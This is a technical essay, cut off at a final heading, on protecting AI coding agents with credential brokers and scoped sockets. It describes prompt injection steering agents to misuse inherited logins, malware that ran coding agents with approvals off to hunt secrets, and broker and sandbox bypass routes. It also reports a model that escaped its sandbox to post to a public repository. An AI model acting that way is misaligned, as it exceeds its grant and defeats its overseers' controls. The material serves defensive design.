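# Brokered credentials and scoped sockets for AI agents that run command-line tools

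## What an agent inherits when it runs a command-line tool

Brokered credentials let an AI agent act on a service such as GitHub or Amazon Web Services (AWS) without giving it the full login of the person it works for. An agent here is a language model and the program that runs it, which together carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Many of those commands start command-line tools, such as `gh` for GitHub, where programmers store and review code; `aws` for the computers and storage that AWS rents out; and `kubectl` for programs running on a Kubernetes cluster. Their makers designed these tools for a person at a keyboard, so each tool automatically finds that person's credentials (the tokens, keys and passwords that prove identity to a service), even when an agent starts it.

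A developer might ask an agent to fix a bug, open a pull request in one GitHub repository (a proposal that the repository's maintainers merge a change) and deploy the fix to one staging service, a copy of the application where the team tests changes before releasing them to customers. The agent only needs permission to push one branch, open one pull request and update one service, but it normally gets permission to do everything the developer can do.

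### How the tools find their credentials

According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, when a user signs in through a web browser, the `gh` tool saves a token in the system credential store, where the operating system protects passwords (the Keychain on a Mac). If no such store works, `gh` writes the token to a plain text file. It also accepts a token from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from whatever started it.

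The `aws` tool looks for credentials in more places, in an order that AWS publishes. It checks command-line options first, then environment variables, then roles (sets of permissions a user can take on temporarily), then the settings of AWS's single sign-on service. Next it checks a credentials file in the user's home directory, an external program that supplies credentials, and a configuration file. Finally, it checks for credentials that AWS makes available to a container or a rented machine. `kubectl` reads a configuration file, by default in the `.kube` directory in the user's home.

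A rented machine may have no credentials file to protect, because it can obtain temporary credentials from the instance metadata service, a small web service that answers only requests from within the machine. Any application running there can reach that service, as Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) points out, and AWS warns in its documentation that authentication does not protect the data.

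All this works for an agent because Linux and macOS decide most access by user account. A program the developer starts runs under the developer's account, and so do any programs it starts. Programs also inherit environment variables. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, takes variables from the shell, and its subprocesses inherit them. Credential stores are a partial exception because some can require the user's consent before releasing a password to an unfamiliar program. This gives limited protection, since the agent can run `gh`, which reads the token, without reading the token itself.

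This arrangement is called ambient authority. A process has a permission because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without naming the permission or being handed it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. Many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, so an installed skill can reach environment variables and files such as `.aws/credentials` even if its stated purpose has nothing to do with AWS.

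A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits the files, processes and network an agent's commands can reach. It removes only the inherited access that its settings cover. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, by default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the working directory but can read almost the whole computer. That includes `~/.aws/credentials` and the SSH login keys in `~/.ssh/`, until someone adds those paths to a deny list. When Anthropic announced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it claimed that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. These statements can both be true if the network filter keeps the keys from leaving the machine. Even then, a command that can read an AWS key and reach AWS can use the key to do damage.

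### One login, two kinds of power

GitHub divides what a token may do into scopes, and a `gh` login has at least `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`. Pull requests depend on `repo`, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes as full access to public and private repositories. Besides code, it covers collaborators, webhooks (addresses that GitHub notifies when something happens in a repository), and an organisation's projects and team memberships. A scope never gives a token more access than the user has, but `repo` can't be limited to a single repository. If the developer administers forty repositories, an agent fixing a bug in one of them can also access the other thirty-nine.

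Deleting a repository requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`, according to GitHub's *gh repo delete*, so a fresh `gh` login cannot do it. But refreshing a login keeps any scopes the user added earlier, according to Arch Linux's *gh auth refresh*, a copy of the tool's manual. A developer who added `delete_repo` in March to delete an abandoned experiment may well still have it in October, and an agent that opens a pull request for the developer then would have it too. ManKier's *gh-auth-refresh* lists an option for removing the scope, but the three minimum scopes, which include `repo`, have to stay.

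Deleting a repository and adding a collaborator belong to the control plane, the interfaces that create, change, delete or grant access to resources. Reading code and proposing a change to it only use the repository. The staging deployment is also a control-plane operation, because it changes a running service, and the developer wants it done. Banning all control-plane operations would therefore block part of the job. The agent needs that one control-plane operation on that one service, but neither `gh` nor `aws` narrows an ordinary login that far.

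### Older ideas: least privilege, capabilities and the confused deputy

None of this is specific to AI. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, which means every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

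Two of their other principles apply directly to brokers. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder say requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. An inherited login doesn't provide this. GitHub checks each request, but the token identifies the developer, so the check cannot separate the developer's requests from the agent's. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless it is explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed.

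*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of borrowed authority causing damage, and Hardy calls the story nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. It recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

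Hardy argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone else granted the licence. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from both the user and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. Checking file names would not have fixed the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some people were entitled to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

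Hardy preferred to solve this problem with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and permits specified operations on it. Saltzer and Schroeder had called it an "unforgeable ticket". The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass along, so the problem does not arise. Hardy was not neutral, because he worked for a company whose operating system was based on capabilities, but his diagnosis holds up independently of that system.

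Unix systems already contain something close to a capability. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give the file descriptor as an example, the number a process uses to refer to an open file or connection. A process has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process, for instance over a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It cannot gain access by guessing the number.

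An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it reads bug reports, web pages and the output of other tools, and some of that text comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a comment under the bug report tells the agent to add a new collaborator to the repository. The stranger who wrote the comment has no right to do that, but the `gh` login may allow it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation, a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted content. It calls for a check at each use of a tool instead of one broad credential granted at the start. Treating injection as an authorisation problem lets developers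 limit what injected text can do without first making the model immune to it.

### One command from start to finish

In a brokered design the strong credential stays out of the agent's reach. A credential broker is a trusted process outside the sandbox that holds or obtains credentials and decides how to use them for the agent. The agent reaches it through a scoped socket, a local communication endpoint behind which the broker accepts only a fixed, small set of requests. The pull request from the example then takes this route:

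1. The agent issues the command that opens a pull request, with a title and the name of its branch.
2. The command starts inside the sandbox, where it finds no GitHub token and no direct route to GitHub.
3. A stand-in for `gh`, or a network setting, directs the request to the scoped socket.
4. The broker identifies the agent session behind the request and compares the request with what the developer granted: this operation, this repository, this branch. It refuses anything that the grant does not cover.
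5. If the request passes, the broker sees to it that a suitable credential accompanies the operation. GitHub makes its own check and creates the pull request.
6. The result, either the address of the new pull request or an error message, goes back into the sandbox, and the agent reads it and carries on.

The staging deployment follows the same route with a different credential and a different grant. Anthropic built something similar for the cloud version of Claude Code. Anthropic says the git program inside the sandbox authenticates to a service outside it with a narrow credential made for this purpose. The service verifies the credential and checks the request, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the configured branch. It attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after both checks pass.

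The main design choice, which step 5 does not spell out, is where to apply the credential. A command proxy is a broker that runs the approved tool itself, outside the sandbox, and returns only its output. Credential injection adds the real credential to a network request after the request leaves the sandbox. A minted credential is a temporary credential that the broker gives to the agent. It is derived from a stronger credential but has fewer permissions and an expiry time.

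Since a minted credential enters the sandbox, designers limit its use. Its time to live, or TTL, is how long it remains valid after issue. A sender-constrained token works only if the caller proves it holds a matching private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. A lease is a recorded grant that gives one holder specified access for a limited time. The broker can revoke a lease early, and a lease can govern access by any of these methods.

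Vendors use these terms inconsistently. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* uses "broker" where Anthropic uses "proxy", and Docker combines "stored secrets" with a "proxy" that supplies credentials to its sandboxes. "Vault" usually means a place to store secrets, though some vaults also issue temporary credentials, which is a broker's job. In what follows, "broker" means the trusted process that decides, whatever the vendor calls it. "Vault" means a store from which a broker may fetch secrets, and "proxy" on its own means something that only relays network traffic.

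Injected text may shape the requests an agent sends to a broker, so DataRobot is a little too generous in arguing that a broker is trustworthy partly because it reads none of the untrusted material that the agent reads. The broker also holds strong credentials and acts for a requester who lacks them, which puts it in the position of Hardy's compiler. If it accepted any request, the agent would regain the developer's full authority. This is why the broker accepts only a small set of requests and requires an explicit grant. These limits protect nothing if the agent can go around them. DataRobot warns that an agent with general network access could carry or fetch a token of its own and contact the service directly. This is a broker bypass, which means reaching the protected service or its credential by a route the broker does not control.

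## What the design defends against, and what it assumes

A broker that handles a developer's GitHub token can provide two guarantees. The first is secrecy, which means that nothing in the agent's sandbox can read the token. The second is limited authority, which means that nothing in the sandbox can use the token's permissions for a purpose the developer did not authorize. A design can provide either guarantee without the other.

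Suppose a proxy outside the sandbox adds the developer's full `gh` token to every request bound for GitHub. The agent never sees the token. But if the agent follows an instruction in a bug report comment to add a collaborator, the proxy attaches the token to that request too, and GitHub carries it out. Suppose instead that the broker gives the agent a token that works in only one repository and expires within an hour. The agent can read and leak this token, but whoever obtains it can do far less than they could with the full token.

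Secrecy is also much easier to demonstrate than limited authority. A vendor can open a sandbox and show that the token isn't there. Showing that authority is limited means going through every request the broker would accept and working out what each could do.

### Five sources of harm

The collaborator example is a case of prompt injection, and no token has to leave the sandbox for it to do damage.

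Malicious code inside the sandbox can act without influencing the model. It may arrive in a skill or a dependency, which is a package of other people's code that the project uses. Because it runs with the same permissions as the agent's own commands, it can read every file visible in the sandbox and send its own requests to the scoped socket. A broker that identifies only the agent session cannot distinguish these requests from the agent's own.

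An agent can also exceed its authorization without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but got around its sandbox and opened a pull request in a public GitHub repository. A grant that named a single repository would have blocked that pull request if the broker had been the only way out of the sandbox.

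The developer's other processes, such as an editor extension or an installed script, are a different problem because they run outside the sandbox. They run under the developer's account, so they can read many of the developer's login files without using the broker. They may also be able to open the broker's socket and impersonate the agent.

Finally, a thief may copy a token and use it from another computer, perhaps long after the agent has finished. The thief calls the service directly, so the request never passes through the broker.

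The table shows what four parts of a brokered design do about each source of harm. "Limits" means harm is still possible, but within narrower bounds.

| Source of harm | Keeping the credential outside the sandbox | Checking each request against a grant | Sandbox limits on files and network | Short life and key binding for issued tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Stops theft of the credential; does nothing about misuse | Limits the agent to granted requests | Limits other routes to the service | Limits how long misuse can last |
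| Malicious code in the sandbox | Stops theft of the credential; does nothing about misuse | Limits the code to the agent's own grant | Limits what it can read and where it can send data | Limits duration; the code may find the key beside the token |
| Agent exceeding its authorization | Does nothing by itself | Stops requests outside the grant; does nothing about unwise ones within it | Limits attempts to go around the broker | Limits duration |
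| Another process of the same user | Does nothing about the developer's other logins | Limits it only if the broker can tell callers apart | Does nothing, because the process is outside | Does nothing about the developer's ordinary login |
| Thief with a copied token | Stops it if no token ever enters the sandbox | Does nothing once the thief has the token | Limits the ways a token can get out | Stops replay without the key; otherwise limits it to the token's lifetime |

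Keeping the credential outside the sandbox protects it well against theft but does very little to prevent misuse. The request check is the main defense against misuse, but it covers only requests that pass through it. The design is weakest against the developer's other programs, because the agent's sandbox does not confine them. Running the broker under a separate user account and removing the strong login from the developer's own files both help.

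### Credential leaks in agent skills

Chen and colleagues measured how often skills expose credentials. On 12 February 2026 they took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and drew a random sample of 17,022. They searched the sample for keywords, then analyzed the skills' instructions and code, and were left with 3,156 that seemed to handle credentials unsafely.

The researchers ran each of these in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials, marked so that they could trace any leak to one skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it read. The study kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or any hostile run. Three reviewers then compared what each skill did with its documentation. They judged 907 harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious. The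 520 vulnerable or malicious skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues.

Most of the careless leaks came from leftover debugging code. Statements that print credentials or other sensitive values accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the vulnerable skills. When a programmer tests a script alone, a printed token appears on their own screen, but an agent framework captures the output and adds it to the text the model reads. An attacker can then use a planted instruction to request the token from the model.

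If a broker keeps real tokens out of the sandbox, such a statement can only print a placeholder. A broker doesn't help with the 107 skills whose developers had left credentials in the published files, because those secrets were exposed before any user installed the skill. Tokens also leak if the broker runs a tool outside the sandbox and returns output that contains them, so brokers have to check that output as well as outgoing requests.

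The number of leaking skills may well be higher. The study began by dropping 8,343 skills that matched no keyword, and its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret copied from one variable to another. However, all the skills came from one marketplace, and the study counted skills, not installations, so it does not show how many users lost anything. Separating carelessness from malice also takes judgement, although the reviewers agreed closely (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

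Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak credentials during normal execution. But 237 of the 520 leaked at most once in three ordinary runs and qualified because of the runs with hostile text, so "normal" must mean that the leak needed no special privileges, not that it happened every time someone used the skill.

### The Nx compromise

In August 2025 attackers used installed coding agents in a theft. Nx, a tool for building software projects, has about six million installs a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, a postmortem from the company that maintains Nx. The first malicious versions appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August, according to the maintainers' security advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database OSV as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025). The registry removed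 the malicious versions of the main package at 10:44 pm.

The theft of the publishing token that made this possible shows that withholding secrets from a job is not enough if its authority is not also limited. An automated job in Nx's GitHub repository checked the titles of incoming pull requests, and a flaw let a crafted title run commands. The maintainers did not at first see how this could expose secrets, because the job had access to none. But it had permission to write to the repository and start other jobs, including the one that published Nx and held the npm token. The attackers used the title check to start the publishing job with altered code, which sent them the token. The maintainers had removed the flawed job from the main branch two days earlier, but copies remained on older branches.

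This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone who gained access to the repository could publish to npm. Nx no longer publishes with stored npm tokens, and a person must now approve each release with a second authentication factor.

When someone installed a malicious version, a script collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked for three command-line agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q), started any it found with approval prompts turned off, and asked them to list files likely to hold secrets. Finally, it used the victim's `gh` login to publish the results in a new public repository on their account.

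The agents played a small part in the theft. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets published, and it examines data from over a thousand of them. About half the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the working directory blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder.

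The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and some 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. The whole leak contained more than 2,000 such secrets, so ordinary code that read environment variables and tokens probably stole most of them. These agents date from 2025, and newer ones may search better or refuse more often. But a defence that relied on the agent refusing would not have prevented most of this theft.

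Docker, which makes sandboxes for coding agents, argues that the same search would find nothing in one of them. The sandbox shows the agent only the project folder and contains placeholders instead of credentials. Docker read one environment variable from inside a sandbox and found a placeholder, which is reasonable evidence that the sandbox keeps that variable's real value secret.

Keeping a token out of the sandbox does not mean that the code inside has limited authority. Docker's sample setup stores the developer's ordinary `gh` token on the host, and a proxy adds it to requests for approved addresses. If GitHub is an approved address and nothing else restricts the requests, malicious code in the sandbox could still create a public repository and upload the project to it. The Nx malware also got its data out by uploading it to public GitHub repositories.

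Some victims did not use Nx in any project but had an Nx extension in the VS Code editor. The extension installed the latest version of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. A sandbox around the agent would not have stopped it, because the editor runs outside the sandbox under the developer's account.

Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories that exposed them. In a second wave, attackers used stolen tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. The share of working tokens fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk. A one-hour token would have expired long before then, though a thief could still have used it within that hour.

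### CB4A's trust boundaries and threats

The Nx malware attacked machines that had no broker. A broker brings risks of its own. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) lists them, along with many of the risks a broker is meant to reduce. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

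Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted the draft on 29 March 2026. It is an individual draft without the IETF's endorsement, and it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. On 25 August the IETF's tracker still showed only the original version, and no successor has been found. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a separate draft from July, proposes a related protocol. CB4A reports no trial of its design, so it is useful here as a checklist.

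CB4A splits the broker into two parts. The decision point compares requests with policy and never handles credentials. The delivery point obtains or creates credentials and makes no policy decisions. An identity service certifies which agent session is calling, a vault stores the strong credentials, and an approval service puts some requests to a person. Between these components run trust boundaries, lines that should stop an attacker who controls one component from automatically controlling the next. Hartman sets out what an attacker would gain at each:

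- An attacker who takes over the agent can use its identity until its certificate expires, by default after an hour.
- An attacker who takes over the identity service can submit requests but cannot approve them.
- An attacker who takes over the decision point can approve requests automatically but cannot read credentials, and a request that needs a person's approval still needs it.
- An attacker who takes over the delivery point can reach active credentials, within the limits the vault imposes.

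The delivery point acts on approvals that the decision point signs, so an attacker who controlled both the decision point and an agent could approve the agent's requests and receive working tokens, at least for requests that don't also need a person's approval. The credentials in the vault would stay secret, but the attacker could use the access they grant.

The appendix gives each threat a severity and describes the risk that remains after CB4A's countermeasures.

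| Threat | Severity | Risk that remains, according to Hartman |
|---|---|---|
| Broker compromise | Critical | The strong credential is briefly in memory while the broker creates a token |
| Failed or slow revocation | High | Services that remember earlier decisions may accept a revoked token for a while |
| Token theft and replay | High | A thief may take the token and its private key together |
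| Approval bypass and fatigue | High | Technical controls cannot fully prevent careless approvals |
| Misleading justifications from an agent | Medium | None, if the broker ignores them when deciding, as CB4A requires |
| Combining several agents' permissions | High | A new deployment has yet to learn what normal behaviour looks like |
| Tampering with the audit log | High | An attacker may control both the broker and the log |
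| Injection into the policy engine | Medium to high | Low, if the implementation is correct |
| Pressure to let requests through when the broker fails | High | The organisation has to enforce its own rules |
| Impersonating an approver | High | A thief may steal the approver's security key |
| Broker bypass | High | Some machines have broad network access or weak isolation |

The draft's abstract mentions ten threats, but its appendix lists eleven. Broker bypass is the last entry, so Hartman may have added it later without correcting the abstract. Broker bypass is an important threat because an agent that can reach the service directly avoids the broker's approvals, permission limits, time limits and log.

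The list covers the five sources of harm unevenly. Token replay has its own entry, but prompt injection is mentioned only elsewhere in the draft, as one way an attacker can compromise an agent. No entry covers an agent that exceeds its authorization without being attacked, although the same request checks would help. The developer's other programs appear in the bypass entry only as places where an agent might find credentials, not as attackers.

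That omission matters most on a laptop. Hartman says the trust model stays the same when one person runs every component on one machine. This is hard to accept because the smallest version of CB4A combines the delivery point with access to the vault, which removes one of the boundaries. If the remaining components also run under the developer's account, the operating system gives them little protection from each other or from the developer's other programs. Hartman concedes that bypass is still a risk on shared development machines without container isolation. To keep the boundaries on a single computer, the developer would have to put the components in separate accounts, containers or virtual machines.

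### What has to hold

These defences all depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system. It enforces file permissions and the sandbox's limits, and the broker can use it to identify which process or account has connected to the socket. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read the broker's memory, however carefully the broker checks requests. Docker reduces this risk by running each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox's kernel does not yet control the host's. The design then depends on the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

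The sandbox has to hide every other copy of the credential and close every other route to the service. Claude Code leaves `~/.aws/credentials` readable by default, so if a developer sets up a broker for AWS but leaves the old key in that file, an agent that can reach AWS directly can use the key and bypass the broker.

The broker must withstand the agent's requests, some of which may come from malicious code. It is also an attractive target because it gathers strong credentials in one place. LiteLLM, an AI gateway, did the same, and Hartman cites its compromise in March 2026 as a motive for CB4A. Broker compromise is the only threat that Hartman rates critical. Erasing a credential straight after use shortens the exposure, but a broker that creates tokens from a stronger credential must still hold that credential briefly.

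The policy has to match what the developer meant, which is difficult even for a small task. A broker can check that the agent deploys only to the staging service. But the agent wrote some of the code it deploys, and that code will run with the service's permissions. If the service can read a customer database, permission to deploy also gives the agent a way to read it, even if the developer didn't think of that.

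## Sockets that accept only approved requests

When the broker and the agent run on the same computer, the agent usually sends requests to the broker through a Unix domain socket. The socket normally appears as a file, so file permissions can limit which programs connect to it.

### How a request reaches the broker

In the staging deployment example, the broker has a grant that lets this task deploy to one service, and the agent needs a way to request the deployment.

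1. The broker creates a socket and binds it to a path, such as `/run/broker/task-17/deploy.sock`. It needs permission to write in that directory, and Linux limits the path to 108 bytes.
2. The broker sets the permissions. According to Linux man-pages' *unix* (2026), a new socket file has every permission except those that the process's umask (a list of permissions to withhold) removes. A careful broker tightens the umask first, or corrects the permissions before it starts to listen.
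3. Whoever starts the sandbox mounts the socket's directory into it, so the path exists inside. Code in the sandbox must not be able to write in that directory, because it could then replace the socket with its own.
4. A client in the sandbox, such as a stand-in for `aws`, connects to the path. Linux refuses the connection unless the client has write permission on the socket.
5. The broker asks the kernel for the client's identity. A socket option called `SO_PEERCRED` returns the process ID, user ID and group ID that the client had when it connected. The kernel supplies these values, so the client cannot simply claim to be someone else.
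6. The broker reads the request, up to a fixed size and for a few seconds at most. It refuses any operation or field it does not recognise, then compares the rest with the grant.

Step 6 needs a rule for where a request ends, because a stream socket delivers bytes without marking message boundaries. In tsafe, a program that stores secrets, *agent.rs* defines each request as one line of JSON, a common text format for data. Each connection carries one request and one response.

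File permissions don't protect Linux's abstract sockets, which have a name but no file. Any process in the same network namespace (the part of the kernel's networking that a group of processes can see) may be able to connect to them. *Security Policy*, from a sandbox for agents on shared computing clusters, lists this as a known limitation. Some older systems also ignore permissions on socket files, so placing a socket in a private directory protects it better than setting permissions on the socket itself.

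The identity in step 5 may also belong to the wrong program. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests that tools which expect a network port can connect to a relay inside the container, which passes their traffic to the socket. The broker then receives the relay's identity, whichever program sent the request. If the tools run in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the host's kernel cannot identify the processes inside. For that setup, Anthropic describes using vsock, a type of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host.

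### When holding a connection is the permission

An open connection resembles a capability because, as with any file descriptor, only a process that holds it can use it. The holder can pass it to another process over a Unix socket in an `SCM_RIGHTS` message, which can carry up to 253 descriptors. The receiver then shares the same open connection, usually under a different descriptor number.

The socket's path is less like a capability, because any process that can see the path and has the right permissions can open a new connection. This is ambient authority again, but over a much smaller set of operations.

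A broker can avoid using a socket path by creating a pair of connected sockets, keeping one and passing the other to the sandbox. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* recommends explicitly passing a connection like this, rather than opening local networking generally, when a program needs only one connection. But `SO_PEERCRED` on such a pair identifies the process that created it, which may be the broker, so the broker has to record which task received which connection. Each command the agent starts must also inherit the descriptor, and ordinary tools expect a path or an address, which probably explains why paths are more common.

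A socket only carries bytes. The broker's protocol determines what a caller can do through it by defining which requests the broker understands, which values it accepts and which results it returns. If the protocol allows it, a socket with correct file permissions can still give its caller control of the whole computer.

### Docker, the SSH agent and a deployment socket

Programs use Docker's socket to send commands to the Docker daemon, the background process that runs containers. Docker's *Advanced configurations*, written for an experimental version of its sandboxes, warns that the daemon has root-level privileges, meaning full control of the system. An agent with access to the socket can start or stop any container on the host, including those unrelated to its task, and may be able to escape its sandbox. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, which accompanies a secure setup for Claude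 Code, calls container sockets "root-equivalent" over whatever the daemon can mount. For Podman, a similar tool, that includes all users' home directories on a Mac by default, with write access.

The SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI that holds private keys for logging in to other computers, has a much smaller protocol. A caller sends data through the SSH agent's socket and receives a signature but never the key, which protects the key from theft.

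An SSH agent offers limited protection against misuse, because a request to sign doesn't show what the signature is for. Git can use the same agent to sign a commit and to log in to GitHub for a push. Newer versions of OpenSSH can restrict a key to named hosts, but a login to GitHub works for every repository the developer can change. A hardware key can require a touch before it signs, so the developer can refuse, but most such keys have no screen to show what the signature will authorise.

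A deployment socket can be narrower still. The broker accepts only the operation "deploy this build to staging", and the agent supplies only the cryptographic hash that identifies the build. The grant fixes the service, the account and the credential, so the request has no field for any of them. The broker also checks that the hash belongs to a build produced by the project's own build system. Text planted in a bug report cannot redirect the deployment to production, but it can still influence which build the agent chooses or make the agent deploy the same build repeatedly.

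| Socket | What the caller can request | What the caller receives | Damage a misled agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker daemon | Almost any operation on containers | Output and control of containers | Take over the host |
| SSH agent | A signature with a loaded key | The signature, never the key | Log in or sign as the developer wherever the key works |
| Deployment broker | Deployment of one approved build to staging | Success or an error | Put an unsuitable build on staging |

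A socket can accept few operations and still give broad access. tsafe's protocol for ordinary users has only three operations: open a vault, end the session and check that the service is alive. But a successful request to open a vault returns the vault's password in plain text, so the socket would expose everything in the vault for a single permitted command.

Developers can also put a filter in front of a broad protocol. Apache Magpie's container gateway has the only connection to the real Docker or Podman daemon and gives the sandbox two separate sockets. The gateway refuses requests to mount directories outside an approved list and requests that involve containers from other projects. The error message names the rule that the request broke, so the developer can see what to change.

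Filtering requests makes some Docker functions unavailable. Docker's newer build system, BuildKit, sends its commands in a stream that the gateway cannot inspect, so the gateway blocks it. Apache Airflow's development tool, breeze, depends on BuildKit and on two other things the gateway blocks, so Magpie advises the agent to stop and report the problem to the user. A purpose-built deployment request avoids this difficulty because the broker doesn't have to interpret Docker's full interface, but someone has to write and maintain each new operation.

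### One socket per task or one shared socket

The broker can create a separate socket for each task and mount it only in that task's sandbox. A request on the `task-17` socket then belongs to task 17, and the sandbox needs no secret to prove it. The broker can also allow different operations on each socket, such as one set for a task that fixes a bug and another for a task that updates documentation.

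Apache Magpie comes close to this arrangement. It runs one gateway, with its own pair of sockets, for each worktree (a separate working copy of a repository). Agent sessions in the same worktree still share a gateway. According to Apache Magpie, a gateway may stop when another session on the project ends, so one task can interrupt another.

With a shared socket, every client connects to the same path and sends a token that identifies its session. tsafe puts a 32-byte token in an environment variable alongside the socket's address. Some programs, such as background terminals in the VS Code editor, do not inherit that variable, so tsafe also writes the token to a file that only its owner may read. Any program running under the owner's account can read that file, so in practice the token separates accounts better than it separates programs.

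tsafe also requires each request to state the caller's process ID, which must match the ID that the kernel reports. This adds little against a program that already has the token, because every program knows its own process ID. A second protocol in the same file is stricter. It records the process ID and token from the first request and compares later requests with that record. That suits one long-running process, but a coding agent usually starts a new process for each command, so tying its grant to the first one would block the second.

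Leaking a token for a shared socket is also worse than leaking the path to a separate one. If a debugging statement prints the token, another sandbox with access to the shared socket can use the first task's grant, whereas a leaked path is useless to a sandbox that does not contain it. Separate sockets are therefore the better default for the pull request and the deployment. Tokens make sense where several tasks must share one relay, if the broker looks up each token's grant and does not let the client describe its own permissions.

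### What current agent sandboxes permit

The strongest common arrangement is a container with no network. Anthropic's deployment guide for Claude Code describes this setup, with a proxy running on the host and the proxy's Unix socket mounted into the container. The proxy can limit which domains the agent reaches, add credentials and log the traffic. The container has its own network namespace, so the agent cannot reach the host's abstract sockets either. The mounted socket still gives fairly broad access, and Anthropic warns that the agent can send data to any domain the proxy allows.

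Claude Code's own sandbox is easier to use and has more exceptions. It is off by default, and it covers shell commands but not the other programs that Claude Code starts, such as hooks and local tool servers. The `allowUnixSockets` setting lets sandboxed commands use particular sockets. Anthropic warns that this can let commands bypass the sandbox and gives Docker's socket as an example. Apache Magpie automatically rejects settings that contain a socket with a name like `docker.sock`, unless the socket belongs to the gateway.

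The macOS sandbox has separate permissions for seeing a socket and connecting to it. If a developer grants only the first, the SSH agent's socket appears in a directory listing, but connecting to it fails.

Socket control is less precise on Linux, where Claude Code can use a seccomp filter, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). The filter can check the type of socket requested, but it cannot read the socket's path, which the program stores elsewhere in its memory. It therefore rejects any attempt to create a Unix socket, before the program has named a path, and file permissions make no difference. Apache Magpie's developers gave sandboxed commands permission to read and write a signing program's directories, and a signed commit still failed.

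Claude Code's documentation describes the filter as optional, so a Linux machine may lack it. WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, uses a Unix socket to send the host requests to start Windows programs. Only the filter blocks that socket, so a sandboxed Linux command could start a Windows program outside the sandbox if the filter is missing.

On Linux, `allowUnixSockets` has no effect, according to Apache Magpie. A developer who wants to add one scoped socket has to set `allowAllUnixSockets`, which permits every socket visible in the sandbox, and then deny access to the other sockets' paths. Running all of Claude Code in a container with only the broker's socket mounted is simpler.

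Blocking every Unix socket also breaks ordinary software. *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox* (2025), a change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, allowed some again so that tools such as `cargo clippy`, which checks Rust code, could run. According to its notes, someone should still check whether commands could inherit an open socket. Codex's sandbox may well have changed since.

Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself and the programs it starts, could not block connections to Unix sockets until recently. The Linux kernel mailing list's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, from April 2026, includes a new right that controls these connections by path. Documentation on the Linux security module mailing list lists the right as available from version 9 of Landlock's interface. According to the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v8 00/12] landlock*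 (2026), it restricts only connections that leave the restricted group of processes. Build tools could therefore keep connecting to each other, while the broker's socket would be the only one they could reach outside the group. Sandboxes have to adopt the new right before agents benefit from it.

### How scoped sockets fail, and the remedies

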